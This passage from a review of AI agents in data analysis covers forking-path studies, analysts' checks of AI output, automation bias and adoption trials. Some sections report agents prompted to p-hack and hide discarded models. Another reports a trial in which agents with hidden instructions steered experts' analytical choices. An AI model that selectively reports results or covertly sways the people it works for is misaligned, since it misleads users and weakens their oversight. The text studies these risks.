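A model still does the rating, and a single rating can decide the outcome. In one of the ten published studies that Gao and Xiao assessed this way, the rating agent chose one accepted method of calculating significance, and the published finding held in none of 180 combinations. A model from a second company chose another accepted method, and the finding held in 38% of its combinations.

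A large share of supporting paths doesn't make a claim true either. In another of the studies, 91 of 192 combinations supported the published effect, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it. In Yang's health records, if most agents had made the wrong adjustment, the correct result would have looked extreme.

### Finding choices that nobody listed

Researchers who study analysis paths usually classify them using a fixed list of choices, such as which variables to adjust for. Bertran and colleagues had such a list for the referee data, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted from one group of runs did not fit it. Balaji and colleagues built a system, ForkSCOPE, that derives the list from the analyses instead.

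The method starts by separating the lines in each script that make an analytical decision from those that don't, such as lines that load a file. It matches the decisions to the written report, then merges those that do the same thing in different words into a single option. Finally, it groups rival options into forks. Two options are rivals if a competent analyst couldn't use both in one script. An analyst can adjust for both a player's position and his league, so those adjustments belong to different forks. But an analyst can't both count players with medium skin tone as dark and leave them out, so those options belong to the same fork.

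Balaji and colleagues applied the system to 204 of the AI analyses of the referee data and 19 scripts from the original human teams. It found 317 forks with 777 options. Bertran and colleagues' list had no counterpart for 60% of the most often encountered decisions. The omissions included code that switched off all warnings, and searches through alternative models that didn't appear in the submitted script.

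Most forks were rare, and only 17 were both contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. The choice of how to calculate standard errors, which measure an estimate's uncertainty, had the strongest association with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. The choices were not assigned at random, so this association does not prove that the standard-error choice caused the differences.

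The count of 317 is uncertain, since it ranged from about 281 to 317 when Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step ten times on identical input. The common forks were more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached appeared again in a second, independent run of the whole system. A person can inspect the code behind each fork and correct the grouping, but the researchers have not yet tested how well people do this. ForkSCOPE also can't find an option that no analyst in the collection tried.

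### Cheaper searching, cheaper checking

An agent in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 models and write up one of them. Anyone who wants a particular conclusion can do the same and delete the other 99 models. Before AI agents, such a search took skill and many hours, which limited how often people did it.

The same drop in cost makes it affordable to report the full range of results. The original human study took about 27 person-years, while Gao and Xiao's version with 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Their assessments of published studies cost between $28 and $96 each. In one study, all 216 combinations agreed with the published direction, which is stronger support than an ordinary paper can offer, though the typical effect was about half the published size. In another, only 22% of the informative combinations agreed with the published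 direction, and none of those was significant. The ten studies were not a random sample, so they don't show how common either outcome is.

Access to the data now matters more than cost in deciding who benefits more, the person searching for a convenient result or the person checking it. The person searching already has the data, but anyone checking the result needs access to them. Sceptical readers can now run alternative analyses without the analyst's help if the data are open. But most companies keep their data private, so their analysts can search easily while outsiders can't check the results. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. This would expose an instruction to p-hack if the analyst disclosed it honestly, but not the beliefs that Yang found in models with neutral instructions.

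### What a reviewer can learn from a final report

Miao and colleagues submitted their agents' 160 final analyses to an AI reviewer, which passed 137 of them, or 86%. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40, with three reviewers for each, and 31, or 78%, passed by majority vote. Analyses from the opposing personas passed the AI review at similar rates, so that review could not separate the two sides by quality.

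A pass means that most reviewers saw no major error in a summary of the methods, which doesn't prove that the analysis was sound. The summary was about as detailed as a published paper, and the reviewers didn't see the code or the other 99 results. Another AI agent had already repaired some statistical faults. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

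Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which had the full transcripts, rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking persona and 23% of those with the neutral one. The two studies used different tasks and standards, so their overall pass rates are not comparable. But the auditor could see an agent try one model after another, which a summary of the final model would not show.

Reports also omit many of the choices behind their results. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' scripts from the agents' reports, and about 53% for the human teams. Gao and Xiao found that the ten published studies barely discussed many of the choices that could overturn their conclusions. Five of the studies made a specific claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data did not support. One stated that calculating standard errors a different way did not change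 its results, but every main result lost statistical significance under that method.

A reviewer who has only the final report can judge whether the measure suits the question, whether the stated method suits the data and whether the conclusion goes beyond the estimate. But the report does not show how many other analyses came before the reported one, or whether an equally good analysis would have reversed the conclusion. To find out, the reviewer needs a complete log of the attempts or the data to run the alternatives.

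## How the analyst's work changes and how analysts check AI results

Analysts who work with agents now often see the analysis behind their own reports only after the agent has finished it, as a reviewer would.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online seller that wants to know how many of the products bought in November were returned. One analyst filters a spreadsheet, sees two rows and reports two products. Another asks an AI assistant, which reports five because it added up the units returned instead of counting the products. The assistant's explanation reads well and its code runs, so the analyst accepts the answer until colleagues report a different number.

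The second analyst still had to state the question and judge the result. Systems differ in how much of the work between those steps they automate.

### Four levels of autonomy

Luo, Shen and Luo (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Visual Analytics*, surveyed 55 systems in which language models help people analyse data with charts. They identified four roles for software agents. A planner breaks a request into steps, a creator writes the code and draws the charts, a reviewer checks the output, and a context manager keeps track of the data, code and conversation. The researchers sorted the systems into four levels of autonomy, depending on which roles the software fills and how freely it can change its own steps.

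Suppose a furniture chain's sales fell from $44 million in 2024 to $41 million in 2025, and an analyst has to explain why. The work might divide as follows:

| Level | What the software does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive single agent | Draws the chart the analyst asks for, such as sales by region | Thinks of every question and reads every chart |
| 2. Predefined multi-agent | Runs a fixed sequence: summarises the data, picks charts, draws them, writes captions | States the goal, spots charts that don't help, asks again |
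| 3. Reflective hierarchical agent | Splits the question into parts, such as prices and customer numbers, then inspects its own output and redoes what fails | Approves or changes the plan and judges the explanation |
| 4. Evolvable proactive agent | Flags the fall before anyone asks, rearranges its own steps and proposes the next question | Sets limits, decides which proposals to pursue and when to stop |

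Luo and colleagues put 14 systems at Level 1, 25 at Level 2, 13 at Level 3 and three at Level 4. One of the Level 4 systems, ProactiveVA, monitors how a person uses the screen. If the furniture analyst kept switching between the same two regional charts, ProactiveVA could offer a suggestion that disappears if ignored. General-purpose data agents fit best at Level 3 because they revise their own work.

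The levels describe how a system works, and a higher level does not guarantee a better answer. A Level 3 reviewer that runs on the same language model as the creator may accept the creator's mistakes. The analyst also sees less of the work as the level rises. An analyst who asks a Level 1 system for a chart can inspect the chart for mistakes, but a Level 3 system may return one paragraph about prices based on twenty queries that nobody has read. Luo and colleagues recommend adjusting autonomy to the risk of the task and the user's expertise, and keeping human authority in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

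In *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) describe people and software in the same terms. They reviewed 90 systems published between 2006 and 2025 and classified 207 agents, including human users, by what each could observe, remember, communicate and do. The eleven roles they distinguish are analysing, exploring, visualising, summarising, labelling and ranking data, generating new data, making recommendations, judging results, operating the interface, and instructing other agents.

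In the sales example, the Level 1 analyst explores, instructs and judges, while the software only visualises. By Level 3 the software also explores, instructs its own components and does some of the judging. At Level 4 it recommends questions too. The analyst judges work at every level, but the pieces of work get larger.

In most of the systems that Stähle and colleagues reviewed, the software agents had little autonomy. They mostly acted only when triggered, and people issued most of the instructions. The researchers searched for papers in July 2025, so their review mainly describes the field before data agents became common.

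### What has changed in practice

For *Vibe Analysis* (2026), Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 members of the Data Visualization Society, a community of chart designers, in September and October 2025. The title adapts "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do and lets a language model write it. The designers worked on data in a similar way, by stating a goal, looking at the result and asking for changes.

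Seventeen of the participants used language models to design charts, 13 to clean and reshape data, and 12 to explore it. Eleven also used the models to come up with ideas, although the researchers had expected people to hand over the repetitive technical work and keep the creative work for themselves. Another participant refused to use them for ideas: "Never ideation. I don't want it to corrupt my brain."

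Fourteen said the models made them more efficient, and nine said they could now do things they couldn't before, such as building interactive charts. Five said the kind of work they did, or the way they did it, had changed. One of them said the task had "moved away from coding skills to more prompting" and selecting what was useful.

Making precise corrections could use up the time the AI had saved. One designer asked for a map with certain states shaded, and the model missed one. When asked to add it, the model also shaded the eastern seaboard. It then cleared the seaboard but coloured in the Canadian provinces. The designer finally marked the states by hand with dots.

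Eighteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic had a far larger sample of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki (2026), people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Success depended much more on how well people knew their subject than on their coding background.

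That division of labour can take important decisions away from people, because many important decisions in data analysis look like execution. In the question about revenue per customer, the type of join alone changed the answer from South to North, and few managers would think of the join as part of the plan.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial, which is better evidence of what an agent changes. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them two free months of Claude Code, chosen at random, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects, but they did not submit or post more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for several tasks:

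| Task | With free Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The largest difference was in robustness checks, in which a researcher repeats an analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests some researchers spend the time they save testing their results. But repeating an analysis can also help someone pick the most convenient result, and the percentages don't separate the two uses.

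Several things could explain why the extra projects did not lead to extra papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the papers may still come. Some of the new projects may be weaker ideas that were not worth starting when each one took more work. Or the agent may speed up the coding but not the slow parts, such as deciding what the results mean and whether to trust them.

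Researchers who chose to adopt coding agents produced more than those who didn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But this may be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. The trial, which avoids this problem, found no increase in papers.

Software companies offer a comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents made programmers more productive, but the gain did not fully carry over into finished software. Code review had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

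In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that 669 developers put as much effort into coding after they began using AI agents as they had before, tested somewhat more, and wrote descriptions of their changes that were 77% longer. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

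One study found that reviews are getting slower and the other that they are getting faster, perhaps because they cover different kinds of project. Reviews could be measured in both studies because software teams treat review as a separate step and record it. Analysts working alone with an agent usually have no such step, so it is harder to find out how much they check.

### Inspecting the procedure and inspecting the data

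Chat records show part of how scientists check AI results. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This figure doesn't measure how often they checked answers, because a scientist can check an answer without telling ChatGPT, and a request for revision may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

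Gu and colleagues gave 22 analysts at a large software company finished analyses by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's 2023 data analysis tool, and asked whether the answers were right. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original table and every intermediate one. They thought aloud as they worked, but could not ask the AI questions.

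The analysts checked the AI's results in two ways. Sometimes they inspected the procedure, asking what the AI had done and whether they would have done the same. One analyst who had never used Python worked out the steps in SQL, a database language, and compared them with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code. At other times they inspected the data, asking whether the values made sense. In a task to find the top-rated Nivea products, one analyst looked through the tables and found a second brand name, "Nivea Men", which the AI had missed.

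Analysts began 41 of the 52 recorded checks by inspecting the procedure. They often changed approach when something seemed wrong. On 31 occasions they noticed a possible problem and kept investigating. On 17 of these they went on to inspect the data, and in 13 of those 17 they had been inspecting the procedure just before.

Checking the procedure before the data makes sense, because analysts can spot possible errors in the procedure and then use the data to see whether they occurred. For a question about incoming flights, one analyst read the procedure and suspected that the AI had not grouped the rows by flight code, which would count the same flight many times. The analyst then looked at the result table to confirm this.

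Analysts also noticed problems in the data first and then looked for the cause in the AI's procedure. The analyst with the Nivea task saw that more than five products in the original table had the top rating of 5, yet the AI's top five included products with lower ratings. The analyst then went back through the intermediate tables and the code to find the step that caused this.

The analysts in the study were probably checking at their most careful, because the practice task contained a deliberate error to make them vigilant and finding mistakes was their whole job for about 40 minutes. The layout may have encouraged them to start with the procedure, because the AI's explanation filled the main panel while the tables were in a side panel.

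Even so, some errors seem to have slipped through. In 18 of the 52 checks the analyst raised no possible problem along the way, although only 13 checks concerned correct analyses. One analyst had the question about November returns and looked through the original orders by hand. But this person also used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the result when it matched. The expectation came partly from the AI, so it contained the AI's mistake. (Psychologists have studied why motivated people miss such errors, and automation bias is only part of the explanation.)

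The procedure was also easier to inspect in 2023 than it is now. Each task in the study involved a short series of operations, and some analysts completed three or four tasks in a session. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, estimates that a typical project in political science has one to six scripts with 500 to 2,500 lines of code. Rainey wants the researcher to make reasonable decisions, the code to carry them out, and the documentation to make this easy to check. An agent can write a convincing account of its decisions even if the code does something else.

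The code can also be hard to follow. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) at the World Bank report in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* that agents did well on their coding tests but wrote complex code and left the reasons for their analytical decisions unclear. A person checking such code has to work out what it does and then guess the reasons for those decisions.

### Which checks would find a missing year

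Spivak and colleagues also asked their 18 interviewees how they checked results. Most did not fully trust the models, and ten shared AI output with others only after modifying or verifying it. The most common check was looking for visible errors, which eight people mentioned. Only two mentioned reading the code.

Whether these checks work depends on the error. Take the furniture chain again, whose sales over five years were:

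| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ($ million) | 40 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 41 |

Suppose the shops used different tills in 2023, which recorded dates in another format. The agent's code turns dates it can't read into blanks, and a later line removes every row with a blank date, so all of the 2023 data disappear without an error message. Sales now seem to grow from 40 to 42 to 44 and then fall, and the agent attributes the fall to a price rise in January 2025. In the full data, sales dropped by 12% in 2024, the year before the price rise.

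The interviewees' checks would have done as follows:

| Check | People who mentioned it | Would it reveal the missing year? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 | Only if the chart has a gap or someone reads the years on the axis |
| Spot checks | 5 | Probably, if the rows come from the original file |
| Descriptive statistics | 5 | The number of rows and the total would; the minimum, maximum and average might not |
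| Running the code | 4 | No, because the same rows disappear again |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 | Yes, if the comparison covers every year |
| Asking a language model to check | 3 | Perhaps, if it compares row counts before and after |
| Reading the code | 2 | It can raise a suspicion but not settle it |
| Comparing with a trusted source | 2 | Yes, if the source gives sales for 2023 |

Analysts can spot an error by eye when it makes the result look strange, as with a negative price or a map with the wrong states shaded. Here the error makes the result look cleaner than it should. A line chart joins 2022 to 2024 without a break, and a bar chart shows four tidy bars. If the agent reports the price rise only in a sentence, the analyst has no chart to inspect.

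Whether a spot check can reveal missing orders depends on which file the analyst samples from. Suppose the average order is $100, so the original file has 2.17 million orders, of which 500,000 (23%) are from 2023 and missing from the agent's table. If the analyst picks orders from the agent's table and looks them up in the original file, every one will be correct, however many they check. Picking orders from the original file and looking for them in the agent's table can reveal the missing ones. Five random orders picked this way have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.77⁵) of including at least one from 2023, and ten have about a 93% chance.

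Some descriptive statistics may also not reveal the deleted rows. One interviewee compares "the min, the max, the middle" with the source. In this case the first and last dates stay the same, and so does the average order value if customers spent about as much per order in 2023 as in other years. But the number of orders falls from 2.17 million to 1.67 million, and total sales from $217 million to $167 million. The analyst has to calculate the comparison figures from the original file, because a summary the agent made after deleting the rows would match its table.

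Someone reading the code would see one line that turns unreadable dates into blanks and another that deletes rows with blanks. Both steps are common, and the code doesn't show whether they removed three rows or half a million. A careful reader would stop at the first line and count the blanks it produced. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues' analysts noticed a possible problem in the procedure, they went to the data to settle it.

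Some people can't take this route, because they don't write code or because their chatbot supplied a chart without the code behind it, as chatbots often do. Several of Spivak and colleagues' interviewees didn't write code and worked in programs such as Excel and Tableau. For people in either position, the simplest and best check here is to count the orders per year in the original file and in the agent's table, then compare the two lists. This takes a few minutes and will catch almost any large loss of rows.

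It would not have helped with the November returns, where every row was present and the AI counted the wrong thing. To catch that error, the analyst has to compare the definition in the code with the question. The interviewees' favourite checks mostly concern the data, so they are better suited to damaged tables than to misread questions. (Software can support both kinds of check, for example by showing the row count after every step.)

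The counts of people in the table are also based only on what each person happened to mention in an interview of about half an hour. They don't measure how often anyone carried out a check or how many errors it found.

### Amplifier, partner or replacement

Many researchers who use AI agents see them as amplifiers that let a person get more done while remaining in charge. After spending more than a year looking mainly for things that AI could not do, Pepinsky concluded in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026) that Claude Code "seems like a game-changer for social scientists". Rainey thinks that critics can no longer dispute the benefits.

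The trial partly supports this view, because people with an agent started more projects. The link between success and subject knowledge also fits, since an amplifier should help most where the person has something to contribute. But Anthropic, which sells the tool, produced both pieces of evidence, and the trial has not yet shown an increase in finished work.

AI can also spread the same analytical habits to everyone who uses it. When Anthropic published a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, its researchers warned that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could shape how people understand the economy and society. This might happen as it did in Gao and Xiao's study, where every agent that ran on one model chose the same family of measures for market efficiency. Researchers who use that model may make the same choices while believing they are working independently.

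Others describe agents as partners. Stähle and colleagues define mixed-initiative visual analytics as people and AI working together "as equal partners", though the systems they reviewed fell well short of this. Liao and colleagues' chat records support this view better. Scientists exploring a research direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. One of the designers in Spivak and colleagues' study also got from AI a way to frame a topic that they might not have thought of alone.

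A human partner also knows why the work matters and asks when something is unclear. Another interviewee found it much easier to explain a task to a lab mate, who already knew the context, than to a language model. Data agents still tend to pick a meaning for a phrase such as "active customer" without asking. Until they reliably ask, "partner" is a better description of how they contribute ideas than of how they carry out an analysis.

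The case for replacing analysts is that agents can already do much of the work. Singh and colleagues' agents scored between 77% and 81% on the test their team uses to hire research assistants. Singh and colleagues also cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 97% of the results right when they could run and revise their own code, up from 79%.

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations from 4,452 published sets of data and code. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923.

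No team of assistants could do this at a comparable cost. But the workflow started from published articles, so people had already chosen the questions, found the data and decided what would count as an answer. The workflow also creates work, because someone has to decide what to do about 3,460 articles, and a discrepancy may be a rounding difference or a mistake that overturns the paper.

If agents were replacing people on a large scale, research assistants should be among the first replaced, because they clean data, write code and run the first estimates. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for signs of this in 11,718 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The share whose authors thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three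 to five percentage points less often after the release.

The decline is small and may not be due to AI. Outside the bureau's series on research methods, the drop was not concentrated where authors said they had used AI. Acknowledgments also depend on customs about whom to thank. But papers appear long after the research begins, so the figures may not yet reflect the agents of 2026.

The evidence for AI replacing people is strong for particular tasks but weak for whole jobs. Several designers in Spivak and colleagues' study still feared for their jobs, and five felt they had to use AI, either because their employers told them to or because they thought they would otherwise fall behind. The tasks most at risk of being replaced are also the ones on which junior researchers learn to recognise a bad result.

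Wallsten's study is an example of the change it investigates. Claude read the acknowledgments of 11,718 papers, which would once have been a job for research assistants, and carried out the study under Wallsten's direction. ChatGPT ran an independent replication.

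## Automation bias and deference to AI in data analysis

Automation bias is one possible reason the analyst accepted the wrong count of November returns despite looking for mistakes and reading through the original orders. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Much of the evidence still comes from medicine, where researchers can score a decision as right or wrong. Analysts who work with data agents also face choices with no single right answer, and the AI can make those choices for them too.

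### Why people accept wrong output

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medical consultations, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that people who receive an automated cue put less effort into finding other information and thinking through what they have. Checking the output of data agents can take a lot of effort. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even the non-technical staff half of their working week.

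Skipping a check can be sensible if it would take an afternoon and the tool is nearly always right, since the analyst may have more useful work to do. Anyone who relies on a tool that is right 98% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong result. This is automation bias only when people rely on the tool more than its record justifies, or discount evidence that it is wrong.

People may also trust the machine's answer over their own judgment. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists trust in the system among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, along with heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure. Fluent writing might increase that trust, because a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

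According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistake when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. They seem most likely to stop looking when the system reports that a case is normal. The equivalent in data analysis would be an agent's note that it found no problems in the data.

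*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that users of more accurate software are less able to detect the errors it still makes. It also describes "looking but not seeing", in which people open the information that would expose an error and follow the wrong advice anyway. A log showing that an analyst opened the right table is therefore weak evidence that the analyst checked it.

The last proposed cause is anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first number or suggestion they see. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the roll influenced the sentences they chose. In another, estate agents given listings with manipulated prices anchored to those prices as heavily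 as students did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and attributed their estimates to the property's features and their own professional judgement.

Anchoring doesn't require trust in the source, since even a dice roll can sway a legal judgment. It also affects people who do check, and may explain what happened with the November returns, where the analyst's expectation came partly from the AI. Making checks quicker would help people who skip them, but it would do little for someone who has already absorbed the wrong definition.

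### How researchers measure the bias

To measure automation bias, an experimenter can give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. That count alone overstates the bias, because people would have made some of the same mistakes without the advice. Experimenters therefore need a comparison, either with people who got no advice or with the same people's answers before they saw the advice.

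A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt is the source of the much-quoted figure that automation raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. The review pooled experiments on decision-support software. The figure covers only cases in which the software's advice was wrong, and compares people who received that advice with people who worked without it. It does not mean that doctors make 26% more mistakes whenever they use such software. The increase is also relative. If doctors working alone got 20% of those cases wrong, the wrong advice would raise their error rate to about 25%.

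Comparing people's answers before and after they receive advice identifies the errors that the advice caused. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians changed their own correct decision to the system's wrong one in 6% of cases.

Such a percentage can make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose an analyst judges 100 results alone, then judges them again after seeing an AI's verdict on each, and the AI is wrong about 20 of them.

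| | Analyst right at first | Analyst wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 results) | 58, all still right | 22, of which 18 become right |
| AI wrong (20 results) | 12, of which 6 become wrong | 8, all still wrong |

Wrong advice led the analyst to overturn a correct judgement in 6% of all cases, but in half of the 12 cases where it could have done so. The analyst's accuracy still rose from 70% to 82%, because the AI corrected 18 mistakes and caused six. A study would need to report both the overturned judgements, to show the bias, and the accuracy, to show that the AI helped overall.

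A drawback of this design for studying data agents is that it makes people form an opinion before they see the AI's. They may not do this at work, and doing it may weaken the AI's anchoring effect. Studying errors of omission requires a different design, in which the researcher plants a problem that the software doesn't flag and compares how often people find it with and without the software.

### Experiments with annotators, doctors and data scientists

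In one of the largest recent experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), researchers had 2,784 people do a task close to routine data work: extracting greenhouse gas emissions data from corporate reports using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Attitudes predicted people's success better than demographic factors did.

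The result matters for the method of correcting a machine's total with hand labels. In the earlier example, 15 false flags and five misses among 500 transcripts lowered the estimated rate of cheating from 6% to 4%. If the person had seen the machine's labels and left five of the false flags uncorrected, the correction would have been (5 − 10) / 500, or −1 percentage point, and the estimate would have been 5%. The formula's margin of error would not have accounted for this mistake.

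Radiologists showed a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* calls the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

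| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced readers still scored 37 points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. Part of that gap is the help they got from correct suggestions, and the table doesn't show how they would have done without any. The AI was fictitious and wrong in 30% of the later cases, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often a real product would mislead a clinic.

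Similar results come from other medical tasks. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

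Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.) Five of those that found it recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who get paid for small online tasks and benefit from finishing quickly. These workers judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did a task that fitted their work. Three more studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias than the rest.

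The survey attributes much of the bias in earlier work to participants who had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. That is a good objection to studies of online workers and a reason to doubt any single rate of automation bias, but it doesn't show that experts are immune. The survey counted studies without pooling their results, and a study with few experts can miss a real effect. The radiologists were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, though no patient depended on their answers. Expertise and a real stake in the result probably reduce the bias by an amount that varies with the task.

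The most direct evidence on expertise in data analysis comes from a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal et al., 2026), which gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and a data science test that a large US company uses in hiring. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. Scoring only completion would therefore have favored the people who checked less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect weaker skills among those who delegated most.

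### What a checker contributes when errors become rare

A better agent affects how well analysts check its results, as well as the results themselves. In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 results and an analyst checks half of them. If 100 results are wrong, the analyst catches 60% of the wrong ones they check. A better agent gets only 20 wrong, but the analyst has grown used to correct results and catches only 30% of the wrong ones they check.

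| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong results that the analyst checks | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Errors passed on | 70 | 17 |
| Checks for each error caught | about 17 | about 167 |

In general, if E results are wrong, the analyst checks a share c and catches a share d of the errors checked, then the number passed on is:

**E × (1 − c × d)**

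The output is much better, with 17 errors reaching the client instead of 70. But the analyst now removes only three errors in 500 checks, down from 30. Most of that fall is because errors are scarcer. Even at the old catch rate of 60%, the analyst would have caught only six. The further drop from six to three is due to lower vigilance.

If each check takes ten minutes, finding one error used to take less than three hours and now takes about 28. Whether the checks are still worth the time depends on which errors remain. If each of the 17 errors did more than about four times as much harm as each of the 70, the total harm would have gone up. This could happen if the better agent had stopped making mechanical mistakes, such as bad merges, but still misread what the client was asking.

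The checks may also matter when something changes. Suppose a supplier alters the format of a data file and the better agent suddenly gets 200 results wrong. An analyst who still caught 30% of the errors would find 60, enough to raise the alarm, but would miss 140. An analyst who caught 60% would find 120 and miss 80. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of this combination in medicine, where a normally reliable system meets an unfamiliar kind of case and gives a confident wrong answer that a busy clinician doesn't question.

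### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The calculation assumes that each result is either right or wrong, but many choices in an analysis are neither, as the 29 teams with the referee data showed. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who work with an agent still make those choices themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

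Each participant used Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse artificial data about a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had enrolled in an advisory service. The board was deciding whether to subsidise the service for everyone or end it, and would subsidise it only if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the trial, reports that each of four analytical choices could move the estimated effect by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold.

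For each choice there were two defensible options, and a virtual coin flip determined which one the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise the matter when the analysis reached it and to make the best honest case for its side. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. Participants didn't know about any of this. They went with the agent's side in 86% of the decisions:

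| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between the two groups of farms, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

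An agent with no influence would have matched the participants half of the time by chance, so 86% overstates its effect. The researchers compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent opposed it. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. This is consistent with the 86% figure, because if the agent's position decided 72% of the choices and had no effect on the other 28%, half of that 28% would still match it by chance, and 72 + 14 = 86.

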